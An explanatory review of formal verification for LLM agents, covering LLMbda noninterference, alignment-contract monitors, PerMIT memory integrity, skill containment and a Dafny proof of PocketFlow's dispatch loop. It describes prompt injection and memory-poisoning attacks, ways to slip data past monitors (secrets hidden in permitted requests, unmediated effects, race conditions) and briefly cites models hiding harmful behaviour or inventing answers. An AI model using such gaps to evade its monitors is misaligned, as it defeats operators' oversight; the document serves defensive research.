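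### LLMbda, a language for agent conversations

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda so that they could prove such properties. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions, with operations for conversations and labels:

- `@e` sends the value of `e` to the model as a prompt and parses the reply into data or code.
- `fork e` runs `e` in a temporary copy of the conversation, then returns to the original.
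- `clear` empties the conversation.
- `l:e` adds the label `l` to the value of `e`.
- `l ? e` tests whether the value of `e` may flow to label `l`, and `assert l e` stops the program if it may not.
- `endorse l e` relabels an untrusted value as trusted.

A single expression, `fork (let _ = clear in @prompt)`, then quarantines a model. The model reads the untrusted text in an empty conversation, which disappears afterwards. Its reply keeps the label U, but the main conversation stays trusted.

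The rules of the language define statements of the form

*pc* ⊢ *C*, *e* ⇓ *C*′, *V* ▷ *w*, *s*

Here the program *e* starts with conversation *C* and program-counter label *pc*, and finishes with conversation *C*′ and value *V*. The list *s* contains the model's replies during the run, and *w* is their joint probability.

Sending a prompt adds the prompt's label to the conversation. A reply gets the label of the conversation that produced it, and any code in the reply runs with the same label. The proof therefore needs no assumption about what the model writes or how the parser interprets it.

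The language also restricts when a program may change the conversation. Suppose a program sends the prompt "Set x = true" only if a secret is true. If the secret is false, the conversation stays unchanged and public, so an observer could infer the secret even if the conversation were marked as secret in the other case. The interpreter therefore stops the program when it tries to send the prompt, although the stop can still reveal one bit.

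### The noninterference theorem

Because a model's replies are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Let *m* be an observer's level, such as T. Two starting states are indistinguishable at level *m*, written ~ₘ, if they differ only in data that the observer cannot see. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the probabilities of the visible results from two starting states. The theorem is that, for every *m*,

*C*₀ ~ₘ *C*₁ and *e*₀ ~ₘ *e*₁ ⟹ μ₀ and μ₁ are compatible.

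μ₀ and μ₁ are compatible if the larger of their two probabilities for each result add up to at most 1. For example, an agent given one email might send a reminder with probability 0.5, send nothing with probability 0.3 and otherwise never finish. Given another email, it might send a reminder with probability 0.6 and send nothing with probability 0.4. The larger values, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to 1, so the two are compatible. If the second email gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the larger values would be 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1, and the email would have influenced the result in a way the theorem forbids.

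The theorem allows untrusted data to affect whether a program finishes, including whether a label check stops it. If every run finishes, the probabilities must be equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.1 in the compatible example.

The proof uses a second version of the language that skips any computation as soon as its label rises above *m* and returns an empty value.

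1. Skipping can only make a visible result more likely, because the skipped computation might never have finished.
2. The skipping version never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities ω for both starting states.
3. The total of ω is at most 1. Since ω is at least as large as both μ₀ and μ₁, they are compatible.

An agent sometimes has to act on untrusted data, for instance to pay a bill described in a file. Endorsement allows this but weakens the result. Garby and colleagues prove that secrets stay protected in programs that use `endorse`, but untrusted data can influence trusted results in those programs.

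Even without endorsement, the guarantee covers only what a tool's policy checks. In Garby and colleagues' version of the email example, the mail tool requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient, so an attacker cannot change the message but might change who receives it.

### Which LLMbda results concern executable code

The Lean development includes an interpreter, `peval`, which actually runs LLMbda programs. It takes an oracle *o*, a function that supplies the model's reply to each request. Garby and colleagues prove that the probability of any result under the language's rules equals the probability of getting it by running the interpreter with a random oracle:

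μ(*C*′, *V*) = Pr over *o* that `peval` returns (*C*′, *V*) within some number of steps.

This connects the noninterference theorem to an executable program. It assumes that each reply is drawn independently from a fixed distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. A provider that switched models during a run would break this assumption.

| Result or component | What it concerns | Support |
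|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | The rules of the language, for all programs without endorsement | Lean proof |
| Interpreter correctness | `peval`, which is executable | Lean proof, given the assumption about replies |
| Randori, the agent in the case study | An LLMbda program that `peval` executes | The general theorems, plus a benchmark for usefulness |
| Network requests to the model | Executable code outside the proof | Trusted |
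| Connection to the benchmark | Executable Python outside the proof | Trusted |

The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, unlike the Lean4Agent workflow proofs, which depend on the LLMExec axiom. Lean runs `peval` directly, so there is no translation into another language to trust, but Lean's compiler and runtime still have to work correctly. The model of tools is limited because all data sources are part of the LLMbda program, as Garby and colleagues acknowledge.

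### The banking case study

Garby and colleagues tested their agent, Randori, on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Randori writes a program for each task. It first practises on invented bank data, so that it can learn from errors without exposing the planner to untrusted text, and then writes the final program. The researchers ran all 144 combinations of the 16 user tasks and nine attacks three times per model.

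| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacked runs in which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75%) | 432 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
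| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 357 of 357 |

The attack figures for CaMeL include only runs that finished. Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker replaces the file's contents. Randori's program had endorsed the file's data. Without endorsement the attack failed, but Randori also completed fewer tasks (30 of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, down from 36).

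The benchmark is a weak test of the label checks, because CaMeL resisted more than 99% of attacks with its policies off. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so writing the program before reading untrusted data is generally enough to block it. Randori also has an advantage in the comparison of completed tasks, because its policies are less strict than CaMeL's. The evidence for noninterference comes from the proof, and the case study mainly shows that an agent can do useful work under these restrictions.

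### Whether LLMbda came before the PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney describe their May 2026 proof about PocketFlow as, to their knowledge, the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. An earlier version of the LLMbda paper predates that proof and included an interpreter written in Python and a noninterference theorem that assumed a deterministic model. Its stated contributions did not include a proof that the interpreter followed the rules.

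The verified Lean interpreter appears in a later version, which cites work from June 2026 and includes sample runs dated 10 July. Garby and colleagues also credit earlier researchers with noninterference results for particular agent designs, including FIDES in 2025.

One project verifies PocketFlow, an existing framework, and the other verifies LLMbda, a new language in which someone has to write the agent's loop. Moon and Varshney distinguish their work from CaMeL on the grounds that CaMeL is an interpreter and not the framework itself. This distinction is less convincing for LLMbda, because its interpreter calls the model, keeps the conversation and runs the tools. Given these dates, LLMbda does not undermine the claim to the first machine-checked proof about an existing framework, though it would undermine a broader claim to the first formal guarantee for agents that holds whatever the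 model returns.

### Alignment Contracts: limits on a trace of effects

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves limits on an agent's actions. In the main example, an agent tests a client's website for security flaws. It may send up to 10,000 HTTP GET and HEAD requests in total to subdomains of `example.com`, and may report its findings only to the operator's dashboard.

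They write a contract as

*C* = ⟨*S*, *E*_allow, *E*_forbid, *B*, *D*, Res, cost, flows⟩

*S* is the permitted scope, the two *E* terms are the allowed and forbidden effects, *B* sets budgets, and *D* specifies which kinds of data may go to which destinations. The remaining terms help track resources and disclosures. A monitor checks each proposed effect against the contract and the effects that have already happened.

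If a page at `api.example.com` redirects the agent to `admin.example-corp.com`, the monitor allows the first request but blocks the second because its target is out of scope. It also blocks POST requests to permitted addresses and the 10,001st request of any kind.

The main theorem is that every trace the monitor lets through satisfies the contract, whatever the model does. For a trace *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ, this can be written as

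Adm(*e*ₖ, *e*₁…*e*ₖ₋₁, *C*) for every *k* from 1 to *n*,

where Adm means that the contract admits the next effect after the earlier ones. This follows naturally from how the monitor works, since it lets an effect through only when Adm holds. The harder part is showing that a deployed system has such a monitor.

David and colleagues explicitly assume that every real effect in the chosen profile corresponds to a modelled event, and that the monitor observes it before it happens. They call this assumption Effect Observability. Something as ordinary as an encrypted connection can break it, because a monitor in the operating system's kernel then cannot tell a GET request from a POST request. For this contract, the check therefore has to run somewhere with access to the HTTP method.

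Lean checks the core theorems but not whether a deployment meets their assumptions. David and colleagues also assume that the monitor is implemented correctly. Their proofs do not cover mistakes in the contract, effects that bypass the monitor, timing channels or information hidden inside permitted messages. For example, an agent could put a stolen password in the address of a permitted GET request. The disclosure rule would catch this only if the software that describes the request to the monitor declared that the request contained a password.

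### PerMIT: integrity of persistent memory

An agent that remembers information between sessions can carry an attack from one into a later one. A web page might falsely claim that a supplier has a new bank account, and the agent might save the number and use it weeks later. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that treats such a value as untrusted until someone confirms it.

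The main model receives an opaque handle instead of the account number. A separate model with no tools can search the untrusted memory for the number. Before the main model can read the number or pay the account, a confirmation gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person, a language model or both can then decide whether to accept the value.

The first theorem, Action Integrity, covers every argument *a* that reaches a sensitive tool *g* at step *n*. In simplified notation,

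Typed(*a*) or, for some *k* ≤ *n*, Endorsedₖ(*a*, *g*).

In other words, the user either typed exactly that value or endorsed it for that tool, at or before the call. The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, is a form of noninterference. It compares two executions, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same user input and other starting conditions but may have different untrusted memory:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

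DT is everything the gate displayed and the decisions made there. Beh is the main model's sequence of operations, tool calls and replies. Hidden memory therefore cannot affect the agent unless it also changes what appears at the gate.

Jiang and colleagues state that a "trusted" value is authorised but not necessarily true. If the user accepts the false account number, both theorems still hold and the agent can pay the attacker. The endorsement applies to the exact value and tool, but not to a particular task, time or position among the tool's arguments, so the agent can reuse the number in a later payment without asking again. The theorems also assume that labels reflect the true source, stored data does not change and the gate displays values faithfully.

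Jiang and colleagues report machine-checked proofs in Lean for the single-user core of both theorems. The guarantee applies to executions that follow the memory interface. Unlike the LLMbda work, theirs reports no proof about the program that runs.

The guarantees for shared memory rest on paper proofs and simulation. When enough users endorse an entry, it becomes "community-confirmed" and new users can use it without confirming it themselves. Action Integrity does not cover this case because it requires an endorsement by the same user. Jiang and colleagues prove, under further assumptions about the community and its verifiers, that the risk of promoting poisoned entries falls as the community grows. They support this with a simulation of five billion promotion attempts.

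PerMIT was also tested on Trojan Hippo, an attack that plants a dormant instruction in memory and activates it in a later session. No attack succeeded when the agent or a lightweight model verified the values. The result is useful evidence about the decisions at the gate, which the theorems take as given.

### Agent skills: containment within declared permissions

A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular job. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes a way to check that a skill uses only the capabilities listed in its manifest, such as reading files or accessing the network. The property is

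Π(τ) ⊆ *D*,

where τ is the trace of a session, Π(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear in it and *D* is the declared set. Metere proposes three layers of checking:

1. Static analysis examines each script without running it and computes a set of possible effects that is at least as large as the real one. The declared capabilities must cover this whole set.
2. A type system checks each tool call that the model requests and rejects any that needs an undeclared capability.
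3. A bounded model checker searches for sequences of calls that break the runtime's rule that real effects must match the approved and executed actions in its log. With ten declared capabilities and sequences of eight calls, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences to cover.

Metere's main theorem is that the three layers together cover the threat model except for the model's freedom to refuse to act. The runtime handles that case at the end of the session by comparing effects with its log. Verification of the language model itself is out of scope.

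Unlike the Lean proofs, this work aims to produce a certificate for each skill that a runtime can check again when it loads the skill. Metere offers proofs in a tool such as Lean or Coq as an option for deployments that need them, not as the main recommendation. The published implementation is in JavaScript and has 53 tests, so anyone relying on a certificate also has to trust that code.

The first layer depends on the analyser being sound. A script that builds a command from a downloaded string could do almost anything, and a sound analyser has to report this, so many flexible scripts would be rejected. The formal definition of containment counts capabilities in denied requests, so a model could violate containment by requesting an undeclared capability even if the runtime refused. The typed interface would have to keep such requests out of the trace.

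### What noninterference and allowlists each catch

Containment does not restrict how a skill combines its permissions. A skill that declares file reading and network access can read a private key and send it to an attacker using only those declared capabilities. An allowlist of tools has the same weakness. If a banking agent may call `send_money`, the allowlist permits the call even when injected text has changed the payee. Noninterference, combined with a check that the payee is trusted, prevents this. A list of approved payees would also help, but it would block legitimate payments to anyone new.

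Noninterference does not restrict actions that depend only on trusted data. If the model misunderstands Alice's request and writes a program that empties her account, everything in that program has the label T. The same is true if the model has a harmful goal of its own, or if Alice asks for something her employer forbids. An allowlist of payees, a spending limit or a request budget can stop these actions whatever their cause.

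An agent can combine noninterference with a spending limit, for example by requiring a trusted payee and limiting each payment to $500. An auditor can check the spending limit from a complete log of payments. To test noninterference, the auditor would have to repeat the task with different untrusted text and compare the results over many runs, since the model's replies vary.

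## Proving a framework's dispatch loop for every model output

An allowlist or a spending limit restrains an agent only if the framework applies it to every action, on every path through its code. Moon and Varshney set out to prove that PocketFlow does this whatever the language model returns.

Moon and Varshney compare the idea to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when operators lose control and so do not depend on the rest of the reactor working. Training a model to behave well gives no such assurance. They cite experiments in which hidden harmful behaviour survived safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer.

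### PocketFlow's graph of nodes

According to Pocket Flow's documentation, the framework is about 100 lines of code and represents an agent as a nested directed graph. Each node does a small job and returns a label, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. A graph, called a flow, can also serve as a node in a larger graph.

An agent that answers questions about a folder might have a node that asks the model what to do next. An edge labelled `read` leads from this node to one that opens a file, and an edge labelled `answer` leads to one that replies to the user. Another edge runs from the file node back to the first node, forming a loop.

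PocketFlow calls these labels actions. In the proof, an action is instead a typed request from the model, with arguments such as a file path. The model can pass four kinds of request to the verified dispatch loop, and Moon and Varshney call this a four-variant action interface.

PocketFlow has no built-in tools or model wrappers, only example implementations. Developers write the code that opens a file, and any check on its path, inside a node. The rule that an agent may read only inside its workspace therefore appears to come from Moon and Varshney's policy, not from PocketFlow's hundred lines of code. They proved that a dispatch loop modelled on PocketFlow's enforces that policy, not that PocketFlow already enforced it.

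### A stand-in that may return any action

The language model appears in the Dafny source as three lines:

```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(c: Constants, v: Variables)
    returns (action: Action)
    requires v.WF(c)
```

Here `c` holds fixed settings such as the workspace root, `v` holds the current state, and the last line requires that state to be well formed. The word `extern` marks a method whose body lies outside Dafny, and no postcondition restricts the result. Moon and Varshney call this stand-in a havoc oracle, after the "havoc" command in verification languages, which gives a variable an arbitrary value.

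In outline, a dispatch loop might handle a read request like this:

```
action := GetActionFromLLM(c, v);
if action is Read(p) then
  if StartsWith(p, c.workspace_root) then emit ReadEvent(p)
  else emit NoEffect
```

To prove that every read stays in the workspace, Dafny has to treat `p` as an arbitrary string, so the proof doesn't depend on the prompt or the model's weights. In the branch that emits a read, the check has already established that `p` begins with the workspace root, as the policy requires. The other branch reads nothing. If a programmer deletes the check, Dafny has to prove that every string begins with the workspace root, which is false, so the proof fails.

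Because a real model adapts to the conversation, Moon and Varshney define an oracle as any function from the history so far to an action. One such function returns harmless actions for 19 steps and then requests a private key. Another follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file. Prompt injection needs no separate treatment, because it can only change which actions arrive, and the proof already covers every action. A model that samples its replies at random becomes an ordinary function once the random draws are fixed, so the result holds for every outcome of the draws.

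The signature also contains a less obvious assumption, called a frame condition. The method lists no objects that it modifies, so the stand-in can choose any action but cannot reset the step counter. When the agent runs, Python code supplies the missing body. Python does not enforce that restriction, so this code belongs to the trusted base.

### States, events and the boundary policy

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a labelled transition system:

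*T* = (*S*, *A*, *E*, *s*⁰, →)

*S* is the set of states, *A* is the action type, *E* is the set of boundary events and *s*⁰ is the initial state. The arrow is the step relation. The statement

*s* –*a*/*e*→ *s*′

means that when the model returns action *a* in state *s*, the framework may produce event *e* and move to state *s*′. It says "may" because the same action can have more than one outcome, as when a search returns different results on different days. A trace is a sequence of such steps that starts from *s*⁰. In a havoc trace, the actions can be any members of *A*, in any order.

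Every state must have at least one step for every action, a condition called totality. Without it, someone could write a model of the framework that has no step for a forbidden request. Every trace of that model would be safe, but the model would not show what the real framework does when such a request arrives. With totality, refusing a request is itself a step, and its event stands for "no effect".

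The boundary policy is a predicate Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that is true or false of each step. For PocketFlow it amounts to three conditions:

- If *e* reads a path, the path begins with the workspace root.
- If *e* calls a tool, the tool is on the allowlist.
- The agent takes another step only while it is within its step limit.

A simpler policy that checks only the state, where the framework records what it has done, can miss violations. For example, a framework might open each file before checking its path and record only the reads that pass. Its records would then show no violation even after it had opened the private key. A policy that includes the event *e* is violated at that read. Moon and Varshney treat rules about the state alone as a special case in which Π does not depend on *a* or *e*.

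### The refinement conditions and the theorem

The proof uses two transition systems with the same action type. The abstract system, *T*_M, contains little more than what the policy needs. The concrete system, *T*_I, models the dispatch loop in detail. The relation *R* pairs abstract states *m* with concrete states *s*, and the relation *Q* pairs abstract events *f* with concrete events *e*. *T*_I refines *T*_M if three conditions hold.

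- **R1.** *R* pairs the two initial states.
- **R2.** Suppose *R* pairs *m* with *s*, and the concrete system can take a step *s* –*a*/*e*→ *s*′. Then the abstract system has a step *m* –*a*/*f*→ *m*′ with the same action, such that *R* pairs *m*′ with *s*′ and *Q* pairs *f* with *e*.
- **R3.** For every such pair of steps, Π_M(*m*, *a*, *f*, *m*′) implies Π_I(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′).

R1 and R2 alone would allow a *Q* that pairs every concrete file read with the abstract event "no effect". The abstract steps would then be safe whatever the framework read. R3 prevents this by requiring the concrete read to satisfy the concrete policy too, which a read outside the workspace could not do.

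Theorem 3.2 assumes that every havoc trace of the abstract system satisfies Π_M at every step (A1) and that *T*_I refines *T*_M (A2). If both hold, every trace of the concrete system satisfies Π_I at every step, whatever oracle chooses the actions. The proof is by induction along the trace.

1. Take any oracle and any concrete trace it can produce, with states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, actions *a*₀, *a*₁, … and events *e*₀, *e*₁, …
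2. By R1, the abstract initial state *m*₀ pairs with *s*₀.
3. Suppose that after *i* steps the abstract system is in a state *m*ᵢ that pairs with *s*ᵢ. The concrete system now takes its next step, with action *a*ᵢ. By R2, the abstract system can take a step with the same action to a state *m*ᵢ₊₁ that pairs with *s*ᵢ₊₁.
4. Repeating this gives an abstract trace with exactly the actions that the oracle chose.
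5. A havoc trace may contain any actions, so this is a havoc trace. By A1, each of its steps satisfies Π_M.
6. By R3, each corresponding concrete step satisfies Π_I.

The model's behaviour enters the proof only at step 5, where it doesn't affect the result. R2 requires every step of the concrete system to have a counterpart in the abstract one. If it instead required only that every abstract step have a concrete counterpart, the proof would fail, because the concrete system could take additional steps, including harmful ones, that the abstract system lacks.

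None of this reasoning is new. Moon and Varshney follow the style of IronFleet, a 2015 project that used Dafny to prove distributed systems correct. The work is in showing that a particular framework satisfies A1 and A2.

### The three invariants that Dafny checks

The Dafny proof of the PocketFlow case has six files.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `Types` | The types of actions and events |
| `BoundarySpec` | The abstract system and its safety predicate |
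| `Containment` | The concrete system |
| `RefinementObligation` | The lemmas that a refinement proof must establish |
| `RefinementProof` | The proof of those lemmas |
| `MainTheorem` | The final result about whole traces |

An auditor would need to read the definitions and the statement of the final result closely. The refinement proof needs less attention, because a mistake there should make Dafny reject it. Searching every file for `assume` statements is still worthwhile, because Dafny accepts them without proof.

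The Dafny proof defines the relations *R* and *Q* as functions. *R* computes an abstract state from each concrete state, and *Q* computes an abstract event from each concrete event, so the verifier does not have to search for the matching abstract step that R2 requires. The lemma `RefinementInit` covers the initial states, and `RefinementNext` covers a single step.

`RefinementNext` also requires facts about the state before the step, and its proof must show that they still hold afterwards. Moon and Varshney use five: the state is well formed, the step count is within its limit, a clause links halting to that limit, the length of the history agrees with the step count, and the end of the history is consistent with the rest of the state. A proof can depend on such facts. For example, if a loop stopped when its history reached a certain length, a limit on the step counter would follow only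 if the length and the counter always agreed.

The final lemma has three conclusions, which hold in every state of every valid trace:

- StartsWith(*p*, `workspace_root`) for every *p* in `read_paths`
- *t* ∈ `allowed_tools` for every *t* in `tool_calls`
- `step_count` ≤ `max_steps`

The tool rule restricts tool names but not their arguments. If the small agent's search tool is on the allowlist, the model may use it to search for anything. The path rule compares the beginning of a string, so the protection it gives depends on how the path is written when the rule is applied.

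These conclusions concern the recorded state, although the lemma also takes the list of events as an input. Moon and Varshney explain that the proof first establishes the policy for events, and that the rules about records follow because only permitted events are recorded. The connection between events and records is worth checking in the source before relying on the result, because the careless framework that reads first and checks later would satisfy all three conclusions as written. The definition of a step excludes that framework only if it ties every read event to an entry in `read_paths`.

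Moon and Varshney list *R* and *Q* among the things a user must trust. That seems overcautious for these three conclusions, because neither relation appears in them and a badly chosen relation would make the proof fail. The relations would matter more if someone used them to define the concrete policy.

In the pen-and-paper definition, a trace is infinite, so a finished agent must keep taking empty steps. The Dafny lemma uses finite sequences, which are enough for safety properties.

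### A run with a limit of three steps

This example returns to the small agent, with `/work` as its workspace, its two tools on the allowlist and the limit reduced to three steps. The agent has its own simpler action type, with requests to read, call a tool or finish. A refused request uses up a step, and the loop ignores any request that arrives after the limit is reached.

| Request | Event | `read_paths` afterwards | `tool_calls` afterwards | `step_count` afterwards |
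|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | empty | empty | 0 |
| read `/work/notes/march.txt` | read of that file | `/work/notes/march.txt` | empty | 1 |
| read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` | no effect | `/work/notes/march.txt` | empty | 2 |
| call `search_text` with "budget" | call to `search_text` | `/work/notes/march.txt` | `search_text` | 3 |
| read `/work/notes/april.txt` | no effect | `/work/notes/march.txt` | `search_text` | 3 |

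The request for the private key produces no read, so it does not violate the policy. In response, the concrete system adds an error message to the conversation. The abstract system has no conversation, so its matching step only raises the count from 1 to 2. The request for `april.txt` names a permitted file but arrives too late, so both systems take an empty step that leaves their states unchanged.

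A tester could try this sequence and many others, but not all of them, because paths and search terms can be any strings. But each step falls into one of six cases: a permitted or refused read, a permitted or refused tool call, a request to finish, or a request that arrives after the run has ended. Dafny can prove that the policy holds in all six cases, and the induction extends the result to every sequence.

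Refused requests count toward the step limit. If they didn't, all three invariants would still hold, but a model that kept requesting the private key could keep the agent running indefinitely. The count would stay at 1 while the bill for model queries grew. Someone who wants the step limit to cap costs should therefore check how the loop counts refusals as well as whether the invariant holds.

### Effect exclusivity and the deployed agent

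Theorem 3.2 concerns events in a mathematical model. Corollary 3.3 extends it to a running agent by assuming that every externally visible boundary effect of the deployed software is represented by some concrete event in *E*_I. Every such effect then satisfies Π_I, whatever the oracle does.

Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. It requires every outside effect available to the agent to go through the typed action interface and be modelled. David and colleagues make a similar assumption, Effect Observability, in their work on alignment contracts. Dafny cannot check either assumption, because both concern everything the deployed software can do, including code that is never passed to the verifier.

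The assumption is easy to break in PocketFlow because nodes contain ordinary Python. A developer might add a node that summarises a document and also downloads any web page the document links to. The download never passes through the dispatch loop as an action, so an attacker who controls the document can make the agent contact any server they choose. The corollary then no longer applies to the agent, although the theorem remains true of the model.

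Moon and Varshney say the guarantee does not cover certain effects unless the interface mediates them, including direct Python calls, file system or network access from elsewhere in the process, and calls into code written in other languages. They recommend reviewing the small amount of code at the interface and isolating the rest of the process.

The model also leaves out concurrency, although PocketFlow's documentation describes nodes that run in parallel. Suppose two branches of an agent share a step counter that stands at 2, with a limit of 3. If both branches check the counter before either raises it, both will take another step and the counter will end at 4. The invariant was proved only for steps that happen one at a time, so it does not rule this out.

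### Two example flows and four runs

Moon and Varshney built a pipeline of language-model calls to generate the PocketFlow proof. The pipeline, itself a PocketFlow graph, takes a flow's source file and produces the specification, the model of the dispatch loop and the refinement proof. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 for writing and reasoning. When Dafny rejected a proof, the pipeline classified the failure and tried to repair the proof file without changing the final theorem. An information barrier and three automatic gates were meant to keep the specifications from being empty or circular.

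The pipeline was tried on two example flows: a file-reading agent that used the four-variant interface, and a retrieval agent that looks up documents before it answers and may open only those on an approved list. The four runs covered versions with and without the barrier.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flows | 2 |
| Runs | 4 |
| Dafny's checking time for each dispatch path | 1.2 to 2.5 seconds |
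| Tokens used in each run | 1.6 to 3.4 million |
| Final proof obligations that Dafny discharged | all |

A dispatch path is a route between nodes in the graph. The pipeline produced and checked a separate set of Dafny files for each path. Checking is fast enough for a developer to repeat after every change. Most of the effort goes into writing the specification and proof, and the token counts indicate that effort better than the checking times do.

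The perfect success rate deserves less weight, because two small flows are too few to estimate how often the pipeline would fail on others. One of the successes also included a vacuous rule. In the retrieval agent's specification written without the barrier, the rule about tools held only because the modelled list of tool calls was always empty. Moon and Varshney found and reported this themselves.

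They also ran the compiled Python on sequences that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. They do not report how many user tasks the verified agents completed or how much the checks slowed the agents down. A developer choosing a framework would want these figures, although this kind of proof doesn't require them.

### Whether the guarantee is independent of the model

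The proof begins only after the parser has turned the model's text into an action. In the abstract on the conference's website, Moon and Varshney write that the framework must enforce the policy "for every possible AI output". The wording in the current version of the paper, "every typed action value the AI can emit", is more accurate.

The guarantee does not depend on the parser reading replies correctly. If the parser misreads a reply and requests the wrong file inside `/work`, the agent does something unhelpful but stays within the policy, because the proof covers that request too. The parser can undermine the guarantee only by doing something other than passing an action to the dispatch loop. For example, a parser that evaluated the model's text as Python code would let the model bypass the loop.

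Even a perfect parser does not control the content of the model's answers. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from the start, because a predicate over typed actions, events and states cannot express them. The small agent could read `march.txt`, invent a budget figure and report it to the user without breaking any of the three rules. It could also tell the user to paste a private key into the next message, because both replies count as ordinary final answers under the policy.

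Other methods address content but give weaker guarantees. Moon and Varshney mention BEAVER, a 2025 tool that computes sound bounds on how often a model's outputs meet constraints such as not leaking personal information. They want to combine such bounds with their own theorem but leave the formal result this requires to future work.

The guarantee is also weaker when the action type is broad. If the type includes a request to run any shell command, or if the allowlist includes a shell tool, a command can delete the user's files without violating the policy. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this and conclude that framework designers should offer narrow, specific actions. A model cannot send email through the dispatch loop if the loop has no action that sends email. Narrow actions make agents less flexible, though, and coding agents are useful largely because they can run commands that nobody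 listed in advance.

According to the notice for a seminar talk on Moon and Varshney's work, the proof applies whether the system is "narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial". They argue that the remaining assumption, that the formal model matches the running software, is about deterministic code, so a more capable AI model does not make the match any worse.

This is true of the match itself, but a deployment can contain gaps that nobody has noticed. Suppose a permitted search tool passes its argument to a shell without escaping it. A weak model might never discover this, but a strong one might use it to read the private key. The theorem does not depend on the model's capability, but the chance that an existing gap leads to harm does. Moon and Varshney's best reply is that engineers can find and repair such gaps in the code, and that each repair works against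 every model. Engineers have no equally reliable way to locate and remove a harmful tendency in a model's weights.

### The comparison with sandboxes

Moon and Varshney rank approaches to AI safety by the strongest guarantee each can achieve. An empirical guarantee covers the tested inputs, a distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a universal guarantee covers every value of the action type. They place red teaming, interpretability and sandboxing at the empirical level, alignment training at the distributional level if its assumptions hold, and only their own approach at the universal level.

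Moon and Varshney's low ranking of sandboxing is fairer as a description of current practice than of what sandboxes can achieve. They point out that Docker, Firecracker and similar products are audited but not formally verified, and the Copy Fail flaw shows that audits can miss vulnerabilities. However, operating-system kernels can be formally verified. Klein and colleagues published a verification of the seL4 kernel in 2009, which Moon and Varshney cite as an example of a proof that leaves out hardware faults. A proof about a kernel can cover every system call that a process might make, much as Moon and Varshney's proof covers every action that a model might return.

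The ranking also assumes that the universal level covers everything the two levels below it cover. That is true only when the guarantees concern the same property of the same system. Even modest red teaming of a whole agent can reveal that it lies to its users or that its parser crashes on a strange reply. The PocketFlow proof covers neither failure because it is about only one part of the agent.

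Moon and Varshney say that only their approach has a formally verified condition behind its guarantee. However, Dafny verified the refinement but not effect exclusivity, and the theorem applies to a deployed agent only if effect exclusivity holds. They recommend using both the verified framework to stop forbidden actions and a sandbox to limit the damage if something bypasses the framework.

### Priority and replication

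Metere's proposal for verifying agent skills, also from May 2026, does not cover a dispatch loop, so it does not contradict Moon and Varshney's claim to the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. Metere notes that LangChain, one of the most widely known frameworks, has no proof layer.

The paper appeared in a workshop at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Searches by title, author and code up to October 2026 found no independent replication, published criticism or public copy of the full proof. The appendix contains the main definitions and lemma statements, and Moon and Varshney keep the rest in a separate artifact. A reader can check the written proof of Theorem 3.2 by hand, but rerunning Dafny on the PocketFlow case would require the complete source.

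## Checking that the proved policy says what was meant

Dafny can verify that the PocketFlow model obeys its three rules, but not that those are the right rules. If they are wrong, the agent could still read the private key even though the proof is valid.

### Three correct proofs that protect nothing

Suppose the small agent's loop contains the `<=` bug, which allows 21 steps instead of 20, and a programmer asks a language model to write a specification for the code. The model derives the postcondition `steps <= max_steps + 1` from the loop, and Dafny proves it. This specification is tautological because it restates what the code does, including the bug.

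Now suppose that the agent can also send email, and the company wants it to write only to company addresses:

```
forall m :: m in sent_mail ==> IsCompanyAddress(m.recipient)
```

If the formal model of the framework never adds anything to `sent_mail`, any property of every message in that list is vacuously true, because the list is empty. The proof succeeds, but the real agent can still email anyone. Contradictory preconditions have a similar effect. A method that requires both `x < 0` and `x > 0` satisfies every postcondition, because no caller can meet its precondition.

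A rule can also be weaker than its author intended. A company may want no customer to receive more than $500 in refunds without a manager's approval. If the formal rule only limits each refund to $500, the agent can pay the same customer $500 ten times.

Dafny reports success in all three cases. To catch the wrong step limit, someone has to take the limit from the user's requirements rather than the loop. To check the email rule, someone needs to search for a run in which the modelled agent sends an email. For the refund rule, someone could list payments the company would want to forbid and check that the rule forbids them.

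### Writing the property without seeing the code

A language model writes the specifications in Moon and Varshney's pipeline, and it could easily produce a property that the code satisfies by copying the code. To guard against this, an information barrier keeps the framework's source code from the step that writes the safety property. That step receives an interface contract, τ, and a property template, π, with fields such as `read_paths`, `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`. The pipeline then locks the property, so that a later step, which sees the source and builds the model of the dispatch loop, cannot weaken it to suit the code.

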